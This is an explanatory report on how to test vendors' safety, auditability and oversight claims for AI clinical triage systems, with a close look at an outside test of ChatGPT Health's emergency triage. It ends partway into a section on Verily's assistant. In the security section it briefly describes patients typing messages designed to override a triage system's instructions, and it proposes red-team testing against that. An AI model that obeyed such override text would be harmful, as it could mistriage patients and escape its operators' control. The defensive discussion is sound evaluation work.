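# Independent evaluation of safety and auditability claims for AI clinical triage systems

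## What AI triage systems do and what their vendors claim

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. Nurses do it in emergency departments and over the telephone, and general practices do it as the day's requests come in. Software has been taking over parts of this work for more than a decade, first as questionnaires with fixed rules and more recently as systems built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. Some of these systems decide how urgent a case is, while others only advise a person who decides. Vendors tend to describe them as safe, auditable, secure, and having a "human in the loop". To check such a claim, evaluators first have to restate it as one that evidence could prove false.

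### Where the software sits

Symptom checkers are the oldest kind of AI triage system. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, describe them as websites and apps in which lay people enter their symptoms and get possible diagnoses and advice on whether, how soon, and at what kind of institution to seek care. Early results varied widely. A systematic review, *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, covers a test of 23 products in which the triage advice was appropriate 57% of the time, with individual products ranging from 33% to 78%. It also covers an NHS England pilot in which four systems agreed with clinical experts in 30% to 95% of cases. Those products are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the spread is a reason not to assume that one product performs as well as another.

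Chatbots now do the same job in free conversation. Infermedica's *Conversational Triage*, for example, combines an LLM with verified medical knowledge so that people can describe a problem in their own words. Many patients use a general chatbot instead of a specialised product. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a figure of over 40 million people a day who ask ChatGPT health questions.

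On telephone lines, a voice agent may speak to callers before the nurse does or take over part of the nurse's work. *When AI picks up* (Orzechowski, 2025) describes an Infermedica agent that collects the caller's symptoms first, which shortens the nurse's call by up to four minutes, according to the company's own figures. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a pilot of a voice agent at the North Carolina institute cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

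General practices and clinics use online forms in which the patient answers structured questions, and the software assigns an urgency to the request or tells the patient where to go. Omaolo, a Finnish service, works this way. The study plan in *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker* compares Omaolo's assessments with those of an experienced primary care nurse, and adds written cases for rare and acute conditions that too few real patients would have.

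Patients in emergency departments may never notice the software. Over 70% of US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, in which a nurse assigns each patient a level from I (most urgent) to V based on vital signs and her own judgement. A risk-score system uses data the hospital already holds to calculate how likely the patient is to need, for example, intensive care. It shows the result to the nurse, who can decide whether to follow it.

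### What makes a system agentic

Vendors now call nearly all of these systems "agentic". The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US body that writes testing guidance for medical AI, provides a usable definition. CHAI's *Agentic AI* includes systems that use tools over several steps, keep a memory or state, work inside the health record, or recommend and carry out actions in a workflow. It excludes static predictive models and basic chatbots that do not act on other systems. By that definition, a risk score on a nurse's screen is not agentic, and neither is a chatbot that only gives advice. AI Front Door, a voice product that Hippocratic AI (2026) announced in April, is clearly agentic because it remembers earlier conversations, coordinates referrals and arranges transport.

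Testing an agent differs from testing a symptom checker, which gives one answer that an evaluator can mark right or wrong. An agent chooses its own steps, so two runs can reach the same good result by different routes, and a run can include an early mistake but still end with a booked appointment. CHAI advises evaluators to compare the agent's proposed steps with expert review or with a set of acceptable plans, because often no single correct path exists.

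### Auditable, secure, supervised

Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents, makes all four claims on one page about patient triage. It promises to escalate every high-risk case, put human-in-the-loop checkpoints on all recommendations, encrypt data and control access to it, and keep detailed audit logs.

Here, "auditable" means that an outsider can reconstruct any decision from the stored records. A good test case is Clinical Escalations, which the San Francisco company Infinitus launched in June 2026. The product monitors routine calls handled by a voice agent, such as those about prescription refills. After every turn, it rates the call from Level 1 to Level 5, in line with an index that nurse call centres use to order their queues. The rating takes account of everything the caller said earlier, and a call that reaches the highest level stays there. When the rating crosses a threshold, the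 software transfers the call, prompts the caller to dial 911, or places the caller in a nurse's queue, depending on what the customer has chosen. In *Introducing Clinical Escalations*, Infinitus promises a "complete, auditable record" of each escalation decision, consisting of the level, the system's confidence, the indicators it detected and its reasoning.

To test that, an auditor would draw decisions at random and try to establish from the records alone what the caller said, which version of the software was running, what it did, and what any human did next. The sample has to include calls that the system did not escalate, since that is where a missed emergency would be. Infinitus says that it scores and logs every exchange, which would cover those calls. But the logged "reasoning" is presumably text generated by a model and may not match what actually produced the rating, so an auditor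 would want the original input and the exact software version in order to run the case again. Infinitus offers the record to its customers' clinical teams, so an outsider would still have to ask for it.

A testable version of "secure" is that a tester with no more access than a patient or a stranger cannot read other people's data, change how the system triages, or make it do something it is not allowed to do. On security, Lyzr describes encryption, access controls and infrastructure that complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. These measures protect against an eavesdropper or a curious employee, but not against a patient who types a message designed to override the system's instructions, because that message arrives through the normal channel. The more an agent can do by itself, the more an attacker can achieve this way. The claim can be checked with a red-team test, in which testers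 deliberately try to make the system misbehave. One successful attack disproves the claim, but a run of failures shows only that these testers did not find a way in with the time they had.

"Human in the loop" means that no decision takes effect until a person with the authority to refuse it has approved it. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, contrast this with "human on the loop", where the system acts by itself while people monitor it and take over the difficult cases. They compare the human on the loop to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office. The system usually selects which cases the human sees. If it mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, it does not escalate the case, and the supervisor has no chance to correct the error. Unless somebody also reviews the cases that were not escalated,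 this kind of oversight is unlikely to catch emergencies that the software fails to recognise.

Vendors do not always distinguish between human approval before advice reaches the patient and human review afterwards. In announcing an automated intake product for medical practices, TriageLogic (2026) states that a nurse reviews and finalises every interaction before completion. It also says that non-urgent requests are "resolved in real time", with home care guidance and immediate scheduling. Both statements can be true if the nurse reviews requests very quickly, or if "completion" means closing the file. Time stamps for the advice and the approval would show which came first. If the patient received the home care advice at 9:02 and the nurse approved it at 9:40, the human was on the loop rather than in it, for that patient at least. Even prior approval can be a weak safeguard where reviewers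 accept whatever the machine proposes, a tendency known as automation bias.

### Measuring safety

A system under-triages when it rates a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triages when it rates a case as more urgent than it is. *Sensitivity*, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true emergencies that the system flags as emergencies. *Specificity* is the share of all other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Both depend on a *reference standard*, the judgement or outcome against which somebody scores the system's answer. "Safe" then becomes: *among the people who actually use it, a named version of the system misses no more than a stated share of emergencies, and flags no more than a stated share of everyone else.*

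Suppose a service handles 10,000 contacts, 2% of which are emergencies, and its triage system has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not an emergency | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,150 | 7,850 | 10,000 |

The system misses 10 emergencies and raises 2,150 alarms, of which 190 (about 9%) are true and 1,960 are false. A nurse who answers these alarms will probably pay less attention to them over time.

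The table also shows how easily a single figure can mislead. This system is right in 8,030 cases, an accuracy of about 80%. A program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate but miss all 200 emergencies. The number of missed emergencies can mislead too, because a program that flagged everyone would miss none and still be useless for triage. The term "under-triage rate" can mean two things, since the ten missed patients are 5% of the emergencies but 0.1% of the contacts.

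The best human baseline has the same ambiguity. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of all visits and over-triaged 28.9%. Their sensitivity for critically ill patients was 66%, so about a third of those patients did not get a suitably urgent rating. Specificity was 83%. An AI system with a "3% under-triage rate" might therefore be far better than these nurses if the rate is a share of critically ill patients, or no better if it is a share of all visits.

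The share of alarms that are true also depends on the proportion of emergencies among the cases. Kopka and Feufel trace most symptom checker studies back to a 2015 design with 45 written cases, or *vignettes*, of which 15 were emergencies, 15 needed ordinary care and 15 needed no care. If the system from the table were tested on a similar set, about 70% of its alarms would be true, even with the same sensitivity and specificity, because one case in three would be an emergency. The share of false alarms in such a test therefore doesn't show how large the burden of false alarms would be in a live service.

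Small test sets also give imprecise estimates. In *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers*, the app Ada correctly triaged 13 of 14 emergency vignettes, a sensitivity of 93%. With only 14 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to nearly 100%.

Infinitus (2026) announced a "0% under-triage rate" for Clinical Escalations and said that the product had not missed an emergency in real use. The company also reports that at one customer the product caught every emergency "without over-triaging". Neither statement includes the number of calls, the number of emergencies, or who decided which calls were emergencies, and the company's evidence page, *Clinical evidence*, does not supply this information. The number of emergencies matters because a system with a true sensitivity of 95% has a 36% chance of catching every one of 20 emergencies. Infinitus requires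 at least 95% recall for the most urgent cases in its synthetic tests before deployment, so a product that only just met this target could easily have a perfect record for a while.

The 0% figure also depends on whether anyone looked for missed cases. If the system rated a caller as routine and the caller collapsed that evening, no escalation log would show an error. Hirsh, Simon and Massey (2007), in *The host hospital 24-hour underreferral rate*, looked for such callers by matching calls to a children's hospital's advice line with the hospital's admission records. Infinitus may have done something similar, or clinicians may have listened to the calls again, but the company has not said whether it did either. Until it does, nobody outside the company can confirm or refute the 0% claim.

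### When doctors disagree about the right answer

All of these measures depend on knowing which cases were emergencies. Usually one or more doctors decide that, and doctors disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench, a large dataset in which physicians judged whether an AI system's replies to health questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, and on 25.8% of those that concerned emergency referrals. They were judging the quality of replies rather than rating urgency directly, so the figures do not carry over exactly to triage, but whether a reply sent the patient to emergency care when it should have is a related question.

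Removing the votes of seven outlying graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, and differences between individual physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variance in the grades. Most of the variance (82%) was tied to the particular case rather than to the physician or the criterion. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while true medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Fuller case descriptions should therefore help somewhat, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variance. Vignette studies also have to deal with missing context. For *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, two physicians had to add details such as the onset of the complaint and the severity of pain to an existing set of cases, because the apps would ask for them and the answers could change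 how the case is interpreted.

Disagreement between doctors limits what any score can show. If two equally competent doctors differ on a quarter of cases, a system that copied the first one perfectly would score 75% against the second. A mediocre system could get the same score, and the hospital could not tell from the score which of the two it had bought. For the same reason, a score of 98% against one doctor's labels shows mostly that the system resembles that doctor.

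Evaluators have two ways around this, and both have drawbacks. Kopka and Feufel recommend two physician panels that rate the cases independently and then discuss their differences until they agree. This gives a steadier standard, but the final label no longer shows which cases were contested, so it would be good practice to publish the first-round votes too. Evaluators can instead use what happened to the patient. Sax and colleagues counted a level III patient as under-triaged if the patient went on to need one of a list of critical interventions, and when clinicians checked 200 records, they agreed with the resulting verdicts 96% of the time. Outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion of a vignette, but using them means judging the nurse by facts she could not have had at the desk. For telephone or online triage, outcomes are also often missing, since a person told to stay at home may recover,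 or die, without entering any record the evaluator can see.

### Degrees of independence

Because so much depends on these choices, it matters who makes them. An evaluation involves at least five tasks: choosing the cases, running the system, scoring the answers, paying for the work, and controlling whether the result is published. "Independently validated" can mean that outsiders did only one of these tasks or all five.

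| Degree | Chooses cases | Runs system | Scores answers | Pays | Controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own test | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Vendor's test with outside help | Vendor | Outsiders | Outsiders | Vendor | Vendor |
| Commissioned evaluation | Outsiders | Outsiders | Outsiders | Vendor | Outsiders, under a prior contract |
| Independent evaluation | Outsiders | Outsiders | Outsiders | Funder with no stake | Outsiders |

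Studies rarely fit a row exactly. For example, a hospital that reports on its own pilot of a system it has bought is not the vendor, but it has a stake in the purchase turning out well.

The choice of cases alone can change a result by a wide margin. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* reports that the same apps gave correct triage advice in 67.8% of vignettes built to represent real users' problems and in 48.9% of traditional ones. Outside evaluators who use traditional vignettes may therefore understate a product's accuracy, just as a vendor who picks easy cases overstates it. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used harder cases, real ones that authorities had on file because someone had triaged them wrongly, and the symptom checker got 91% of them right.

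The person entering the cases can also affect the triage advice. In *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, testers who could enter vignettes however they liked reached only moderate agreement on the resulting advice, with a kappa of 0.51 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). Strict entry rules raised it to 0.71. A vendor's employee who knows which words the software responds to would presumably get better results than a frightened patient. To deal with this, *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* used separate groups of outside general practitioners to write, enter and classify the cases. Scoring needs the same caution, even when the cases come with answers. In *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022) had three independent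 general practitioners reinterpret 139 vignettes that each already had a triage recommendation.

Control over publication gets less attention than it should. If a system misses 15% of emergencies and its vendor runs five tests with 15 emergencies in each, the chance that at least one test shows no misses is about 37%. If the vendor may publish that test and withhold the other four, the resulting paper can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Registering the tests in advance prevents this. Publishing the raw material helps with a different problem, biased scoring. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, a study of a new checker named Avey and five competitors, used independent physicians as testers and posted the vignettes and screenshots of the sessions online, so that sceptics can rescore the answers.

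Outsiders can do all this with written cases and a public app, but to do it with live decisions they need the company or the hospital to open its records. Goodman and Morgan point out that much of the data is now held outside ordinary clinical settings, and researchers will see it only if companies choose to share it.

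## ChatGPT Health: an outside test with written cases

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that gives the public health guidance. One of its stated purposes is to recommend how urgently a user should follow up with a clinician, which is effectively triage. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, began testing it through the ordinary website, without needing the company's help. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure is correct, but it is based on four written cases, and later work suggests that it also depends on the form in which the researchers asked for an answer.

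### How the test worked

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios from 21 fields of medicine and turned each into two vignettes. One contained only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race (black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether someone had offered the patient an opinion about the symptoms, and whether something such as poor insurance or a lack of transport stood in the way of care. The team collected 960 responses, each from a new conversation, between 9 and 11 January, when the product ran on a model called gpt-5-mini.

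The prompt required a short explanation, a confidence score and one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency room now. It also required the system to rely only on the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians independently decided which letters were right, using guidelines that one of them had compiled. For half of the vignettes they settled on a single letter, and for the other half they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. They agreed much more closely (a kappa of 0.90) than the disagreements in HealthBench would lead one to expect, and the shared guidelines probably helped. The test was independent of OpenAI, but all three physicians co-wrote the article, so the answer key was not independent of the people who ran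 the test. They published the vignettes, the key and every response, so others could check their work.

### What ChatGPT Health got wrong

ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies, though some news reports have given the figure as 48%. Four vignettes, with 64 responses in total, had D as their only right answer. ChatGPT Health answered D in 31 of those responses (48.4%) and C in the other 33 (51.6%). The confusion may come from the article's abstract, which mentions dangerous failures at the extremes and then gives the shares that the system got right, 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. NDTV and Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* both reported 52%.

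The four vignettes describe two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In some of those replies, ChatGPT Health mentioned the patient's raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason not to go to hospital at once. In the DKA cases, it named the condition correctly but sometimes advised an appointment within two days.

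When a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Across both sets, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, which lowers the miss rate from 52% to 17%. The rate therefore depends on which emergencies are tested, and neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies among its users. OpenAI may also have changed the model by 27 January, when the team ran the extra cases.

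For non-urgent cases, ChatGPT Health instead over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by one level, and never sent anyone to the emergency room. Measurements made a large difference. For example, when a patient with a sore throat reported a negative strep test, all 16 responses advised staying at home. Without the test result, 13 of 16 responses recommended seeing a doctor. The answer key counts this as an error, though it seems reasonable advice for an untested patient.

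According to the article's abstract, recommendations shifted when family or friends played symptoms down. This holds only for the vignettes with two acceptable letters, where an outside opinion raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The opinions included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. A relative's reassurance does not explain the missed emergencies either. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 15 of 112 responses with an outside opinion and 20 of 112 without one, a difference that could easily be chance.

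Race and sex had no significant effect either, but the test was too small to rule out an effect. The data are compatible with under-triage being anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for black patients.

The suicide alerts are more troubling. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also contained normal blood test results, which do not make such a patient safer. The team then added five more scenarios, and across all seven the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses.

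Ramaswamy and colleagues go further and call the pattern inverted, meaning that alerts were more reliable for a patient with no method in mind than for patients with one. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) gives only weak support for this, though there is good evidence that the alerts are erratic. In its grouping, the banner appeared in 17% of responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, 24% for active thoughts without a method, and 6% for passive thoughts. All the alerts in the first group came from one scenario, and all those in the second came from another. The article and the supplement also differ on whether the patient who becomes suicidal while drinking has a method in mind.

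Having a person review the answers with the lowest confidence scores would not have helped a clinic catch such errors. The scores averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the gap disappeared once the team adjusted for the vignettes' difficulty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports the same problem with other products, which missed 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time.

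OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which is a partial defence. Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that people will bring emergencies to it anyway, that it does not refuse to answer them, and that OpenAI's HealthBench tests emergency referral. They seem right, because the disclaimer does not change the advice that a patient with ketoacidosis receives, though it may matter in court.

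### Four cases, sixteen times over

In the *Peer Review File* (2026), which the journal published with the article, one referee pointed out that the 16 variations had hardly changed the answers, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The authors conceded that the emergency sample was small.

The 64 emergency responses show how consistently ChatGPT Health handles the cases tested, but very little about how it would handle others. The 16 versions of a case differ only in details such as the patient's sex. If ChatGPT Health handles this asthma patient badly, it will tend to do so whether the patient is a man or a woman, so a sixteenth miss adds almost no information to the first fifteen.

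Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 when answers to the same case resemble each other no more than answers to different cases do, and 1 when all answers to the same case are identical. If each case appears *m* times, then *n* answers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. ChatGPT Health missed 13 and 15 of 16 in the two asthma vignettes, and 5 and 0 of 16 in the two DKA vignettes. These counts give a ρ of about 0.6, so the 64 answers are worth about six independent cases. With 64 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 52% would run from about 39% to 64%. With three misses in six cases, it would run from about 12% to 88%. Four vignettes are too few to estimate ρ well, so "six" is itself a rough figure, but it is much closer to the truth than 64.

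The repeats are useful for checking consistency. In the DKA vignette with laboratory results, the same patient got the right advice 11 times and the wrong advice five times, although the messages differed only in details that should not have mattered. A product that gives different answers to the same emergency has a reliability problem, whatever its average score. But each variation ran only once, so the results can't show whether the details or chance caused the different answers.

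### Does the answer format cause the failures?

Patients do not usually ask a chatbot to answer with a single letter. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the failure rate comes from this answer format. Their two studies produced conflicting results.

The first study tested five leading models on 17 new scenarios, including an asthma case, that language models had written under a physician's direction. When the models had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 sent the asthma patient to the emergency room in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When these three models could answer in their own words, each recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts. Two Claude models answered the case correctly every time in both formats. An early version of the paper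 concluded that the failures were due to the format rather than the models' ability.

The second study used the 60 original vignettes and six models, and the conclusion did not hold. The researchers compared the original prompt with a version rewritten in a patient's natural language. They ran the rewritten version once with a free reply and once with a forced letter. A physician checked the rewrites against the originals, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or the content. Two language models then converted the free replies into letters. Accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt. With the rewritten messages, it was 78.7% for free replies and 84.4% for forced letters, so the letter format slightly helped. The researchers have withdrawn their earlier claim in its general form.

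The effect is clearest in the four emergency vignettes. The table gives the number of missed emergencies in the original test and the second study.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, natural message, free reply | Six models, natural message, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
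| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| DKA with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

(Where a cell gives two numbers, the two judging models disagreed.)

The free replies are less alarming than the 50% figure suggests, although that figure appears to confirm the original result. Every reply scored as a miss recommended same-day care. A typical reply advised the DKA patient without measurements to check glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient could not check them. The judging models were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they recorded a C. A physician who reviewed two of these replies considered them safe. When the researchers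 required a letter in response to the same message, the tested models chose D every time.

The direction of the effect also varies between models. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on the vignettes. With natural messages, free replies were 17 percentage points more accurate than letters in one model, but 10 and 7 points less accurate in the other two. Regardless of format, the researchers could tell almost perfectly from a model's internal activity while it was reading a case whether the case was an emergency. Just before the model chose a letter, this signal was weaker, and in one model it had disappeared. This suggests that the format mostly affects how the model turns its reading of a case into an answer, though the researchers do not claim to have shown a cause.

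The 52% from the Mount Sinai study can't be used as a general failure rate for AI triage, or even for ChatGPT Health, because changing the format or the cases can move it by tens of percentage points. But the criticism also has limits. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region, and the six models they used instead may be better than gpt-5-mini. They also ran only one of the 16 variations of each vignette in the second study, and on that variation ChatGPT Health had missed just one of the four emergencies. In a smaller check with the original prompts and all 16 variations, Claude Opus missed the asthma patient without measurements 9 times and the DKA patient without measurements 7 times, so the 17% in the table may understate how often the models miss emergencies.

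ChatGPT Health's written explanations are also evidence that the answer format doesn't fully account for the missed cases. The prompt asked for explanations in plain language, and in the missed cases they mostly matched the letter chosen rather than urging emergency care. In the asthma case, the explanation described the attack as "not clearly life-threatening right now".

Another problem with the asthma vignettes is that the physician who audited the second study did not agree that this patient had to go to the emergency department at once. One physician's disagreement with three others and their guidelines doesn't settle the matter, but most of the 52% failure rate comes from these vignettes. Without them, the rate falls to 5 of 32, about 16%. Those five misses are the hardest to dismiss, because the patient's laboratory results met the definition of DKA.

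### August AI's perfect score

On 4 March, nine days after the article appeared, the San Francisco company August AI published results for its health chatbot on the same test. The company ran the evaluation itself, using the Mount Sinai team's one-message format. In a press release a week later, August AI (2026) announced that the chatbot had correctly identified all 64 emergencies.

A perfect score here, like the 0% that Infinitus announced, does not rule out a true miss rate above zero. The usual upper limit is the highest true miss rate that would still leave a 5% chance of no misses. If the true rate is *p* and the *n* cases are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 64 independent cases, the limit would be 4.6%, and the company could claim with reasonable confidence that its product misses fewer than about one emergency in 20. But the 64 cases are four vignettes in 16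 variations each. With four independent cases, the limit is 53%, and if one counts only the two conditions, it is 78%. A product that misses half of all emergencies would have a 6% chance of catching all four. The same calculation applies to ChatGPT Health's own perfect score on textbook emergencies, where 128 responses came from eight vignettes and the limit is about 31%.

Even these limits hold only if the developer had not seen the questions, and by March anyone could download them with the answers. A company could benefit without cheating. Its engineers may read the article, notice that a competitor's product overlooked rising carbon dioxide in asthma, and improve how their own product handles it. That is good for patients with asthma, but the test can then no longer show whether the product would recognise an emergency that nobody had pointed out. August AI's chief executive gave a rising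 carbon dioxide level as an example of what his product catches, which shows that the company knew the case, though not that it tuned the product to the test. The vignettes may also end up in the training data of later models without anyone intending it.

In a fair repeat, outsiders would write new vignettes after the company had frozen the product, and the company would see them only after scoring was complete. The repeat would also report over-triage, for which the press release gives no figure. Limits on both kinds of error are most convincing when they are set before the test, and Verily, another developer, set limits in advance for its Personal Health Assistant.

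### Strict and lenient scoring

The press release does not define "correctly identified", and the result can depend on the definition. Under a lenient rule that counts an emergency as caught if the system tells the patient to see a doctor within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health would also have caught 64 out of 64, because all of its misses were Cs.

Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, show the same reversal on a larger set of cases. They work for Iyawo Health, which runs a clinical AI platform in Nigeria. They built 200 artificial vignettes of patients with fever from the statistics of 1,200 real visits to Nigerian primary health centres. For each patient, a model must choose between treatment at the centre, referral the same day and immediate referral. Half of the cases require immediate referral. Lenient sensitivity is the share of these that the model refers at all, and strict sensitivity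 is the share it refers immediately.

| | Lenient sensitivity | Strict sensitivity | Mild cases correctly kept at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 23% | 95% |
| Rule: refer everyone now | 100% | 100% | 0% |

All three models score perfectly on the lenient measure, which the first version of the benchmark used as its safety score. On the strict measure, Llama 3.1 8B delayed care in 77 of 100 emergencies, such as meningitis and sepsis. But strict sensitivity can't identify the best model either, because the rule that refers everyone also scores 100% on it.

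Gabriel and Olawuyi therefore assign a penalty to each kind of error. In their default version, the penalty is 20 points for keeping an emergency at the centre, 8 for delaying its referral, and 3 for sending a mild case to hospital immediately. The ranking depends on these penalties. When the penalty for missed emergencies is very high, a rule that refers everyone immediately beats all three models. When the penalty for unnecessary referrals is high because hospitals are nearly full, Llama 3.1 8B comes first, just ahead of a rule that refers everyone the same day. Llama, which delays three quarters of emergencies, can therefore rank best or worst of the three models, and a health authority has to decide which penalties fit its situation before it can interpret the result.

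The paper's own numbers do not support its claim that every model shows at least one of three formally defined failures. It labels Claude Sonnet 4.6 as escalating excessively, which by definition requires a model to keep at most 30% of mild cases at the centre, but Claude kept 52.5%. It also labels Llama 3.3 70B as downgrading emergencies, although the model downgraded none. The sensitivity figures do not depend on these labels.

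The Mount Sinai answer key reflects a similar choice. In 12 of its 30 scenarios, including appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, either C or D counts as correct. ChatGPT Health scored 99.5% on these, but it picked C in 73% of responses. If the physicians had accepted only D, it would have scored about 27% on these scenarios, and the test would have contained 28 emergency vignettes instead of four. The lenient key may well be right, since some of these patients can probably wait a day, but the headline number depends as much on where three physicians drew that line as on ChatGPT Health's answers.

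### What written cases leave out

Rewording a vignette can change a model's answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote clinical cases in a more colourful or more anxious tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender. On cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same, physicians' accuracy hardly changed, while the models' accuracy fell by 1 to 14 percentage points. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, so the size of the effect may have changed. The Mount Sinai team used a single template and did not test other wordings.

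Vignettes also omit most of the work of triage, because someone has already asked the questions, sorted the answers and removed what does not matter. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that it reached its peak within seconds, which would suggest bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot does not ask. The paper cites an experiment with 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which researchers gradually removed information. When the models had the full history, they recognised in 5.2% of cases that they could not yet decide. With only a fifth of the history left, that share rose to 13.8%, whereas a careful nurse would have become much more hesitant.

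The paired vignettes in the Mount Sinai study are a small step in this direction, because one of each pair lacks the measurements. Without them, ChatGPT Health missed the asthma patient slightly more often and the DKA patient less often. But the prompt forbade questions, so the test could not show whether the system would have asked for the missing measurements. This matters because these models often seek more information when they are allowed to. Of the unrestricted replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% included at least one direct question to the patient, and 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

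They propose a scripted conversation as the next experiment. The tester would open with "I've been wheezing since last night" and mention the four puffs of the inhaler and the poor breathing measurements only if the system asked about them. Because the answers are fixed, every product would face the same patient. The evaluator could record whether the system asked about the danger signs before it reassured the patient, and whether its advice became more cautious when the patient did not know the answer. The test would also need scripts for mild cases, to measure over-triage.

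Even scripted patients differ from real ones, because they always understand the question and never ignore the advice. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, in which language models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers entered the complete case. When participants described the case to the same models in their own words, the figure fell below 34.5%, and the participants did no better than people without AI. Only trials with real people, such as those testing AI advice to triage nurses, can measure this kind of loss.

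## Verily's Personal Health Assistant: a developer's test against limits set in advance

In August 2026, Verily, a health technology company in Dallas, published a test that its triage chatbot had failed. The chatbot, Personal Health Assistant (PHA), talks with adults about their symptoms and recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. Before the test, the company set a limit for each of three kinds of error. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) reports that PHA met the limit for over-triage but missed both limits for under-triage.

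### How the test worked

Verily first froze one version of PHA for the whole test. This locked version ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model released on 17 March 2026. PHA is designed to retrieve a user's medical records from a network that healthcare providers share, but the locked version received fixed fields with information such as allergies, chronic conditions and recent laboratory results.

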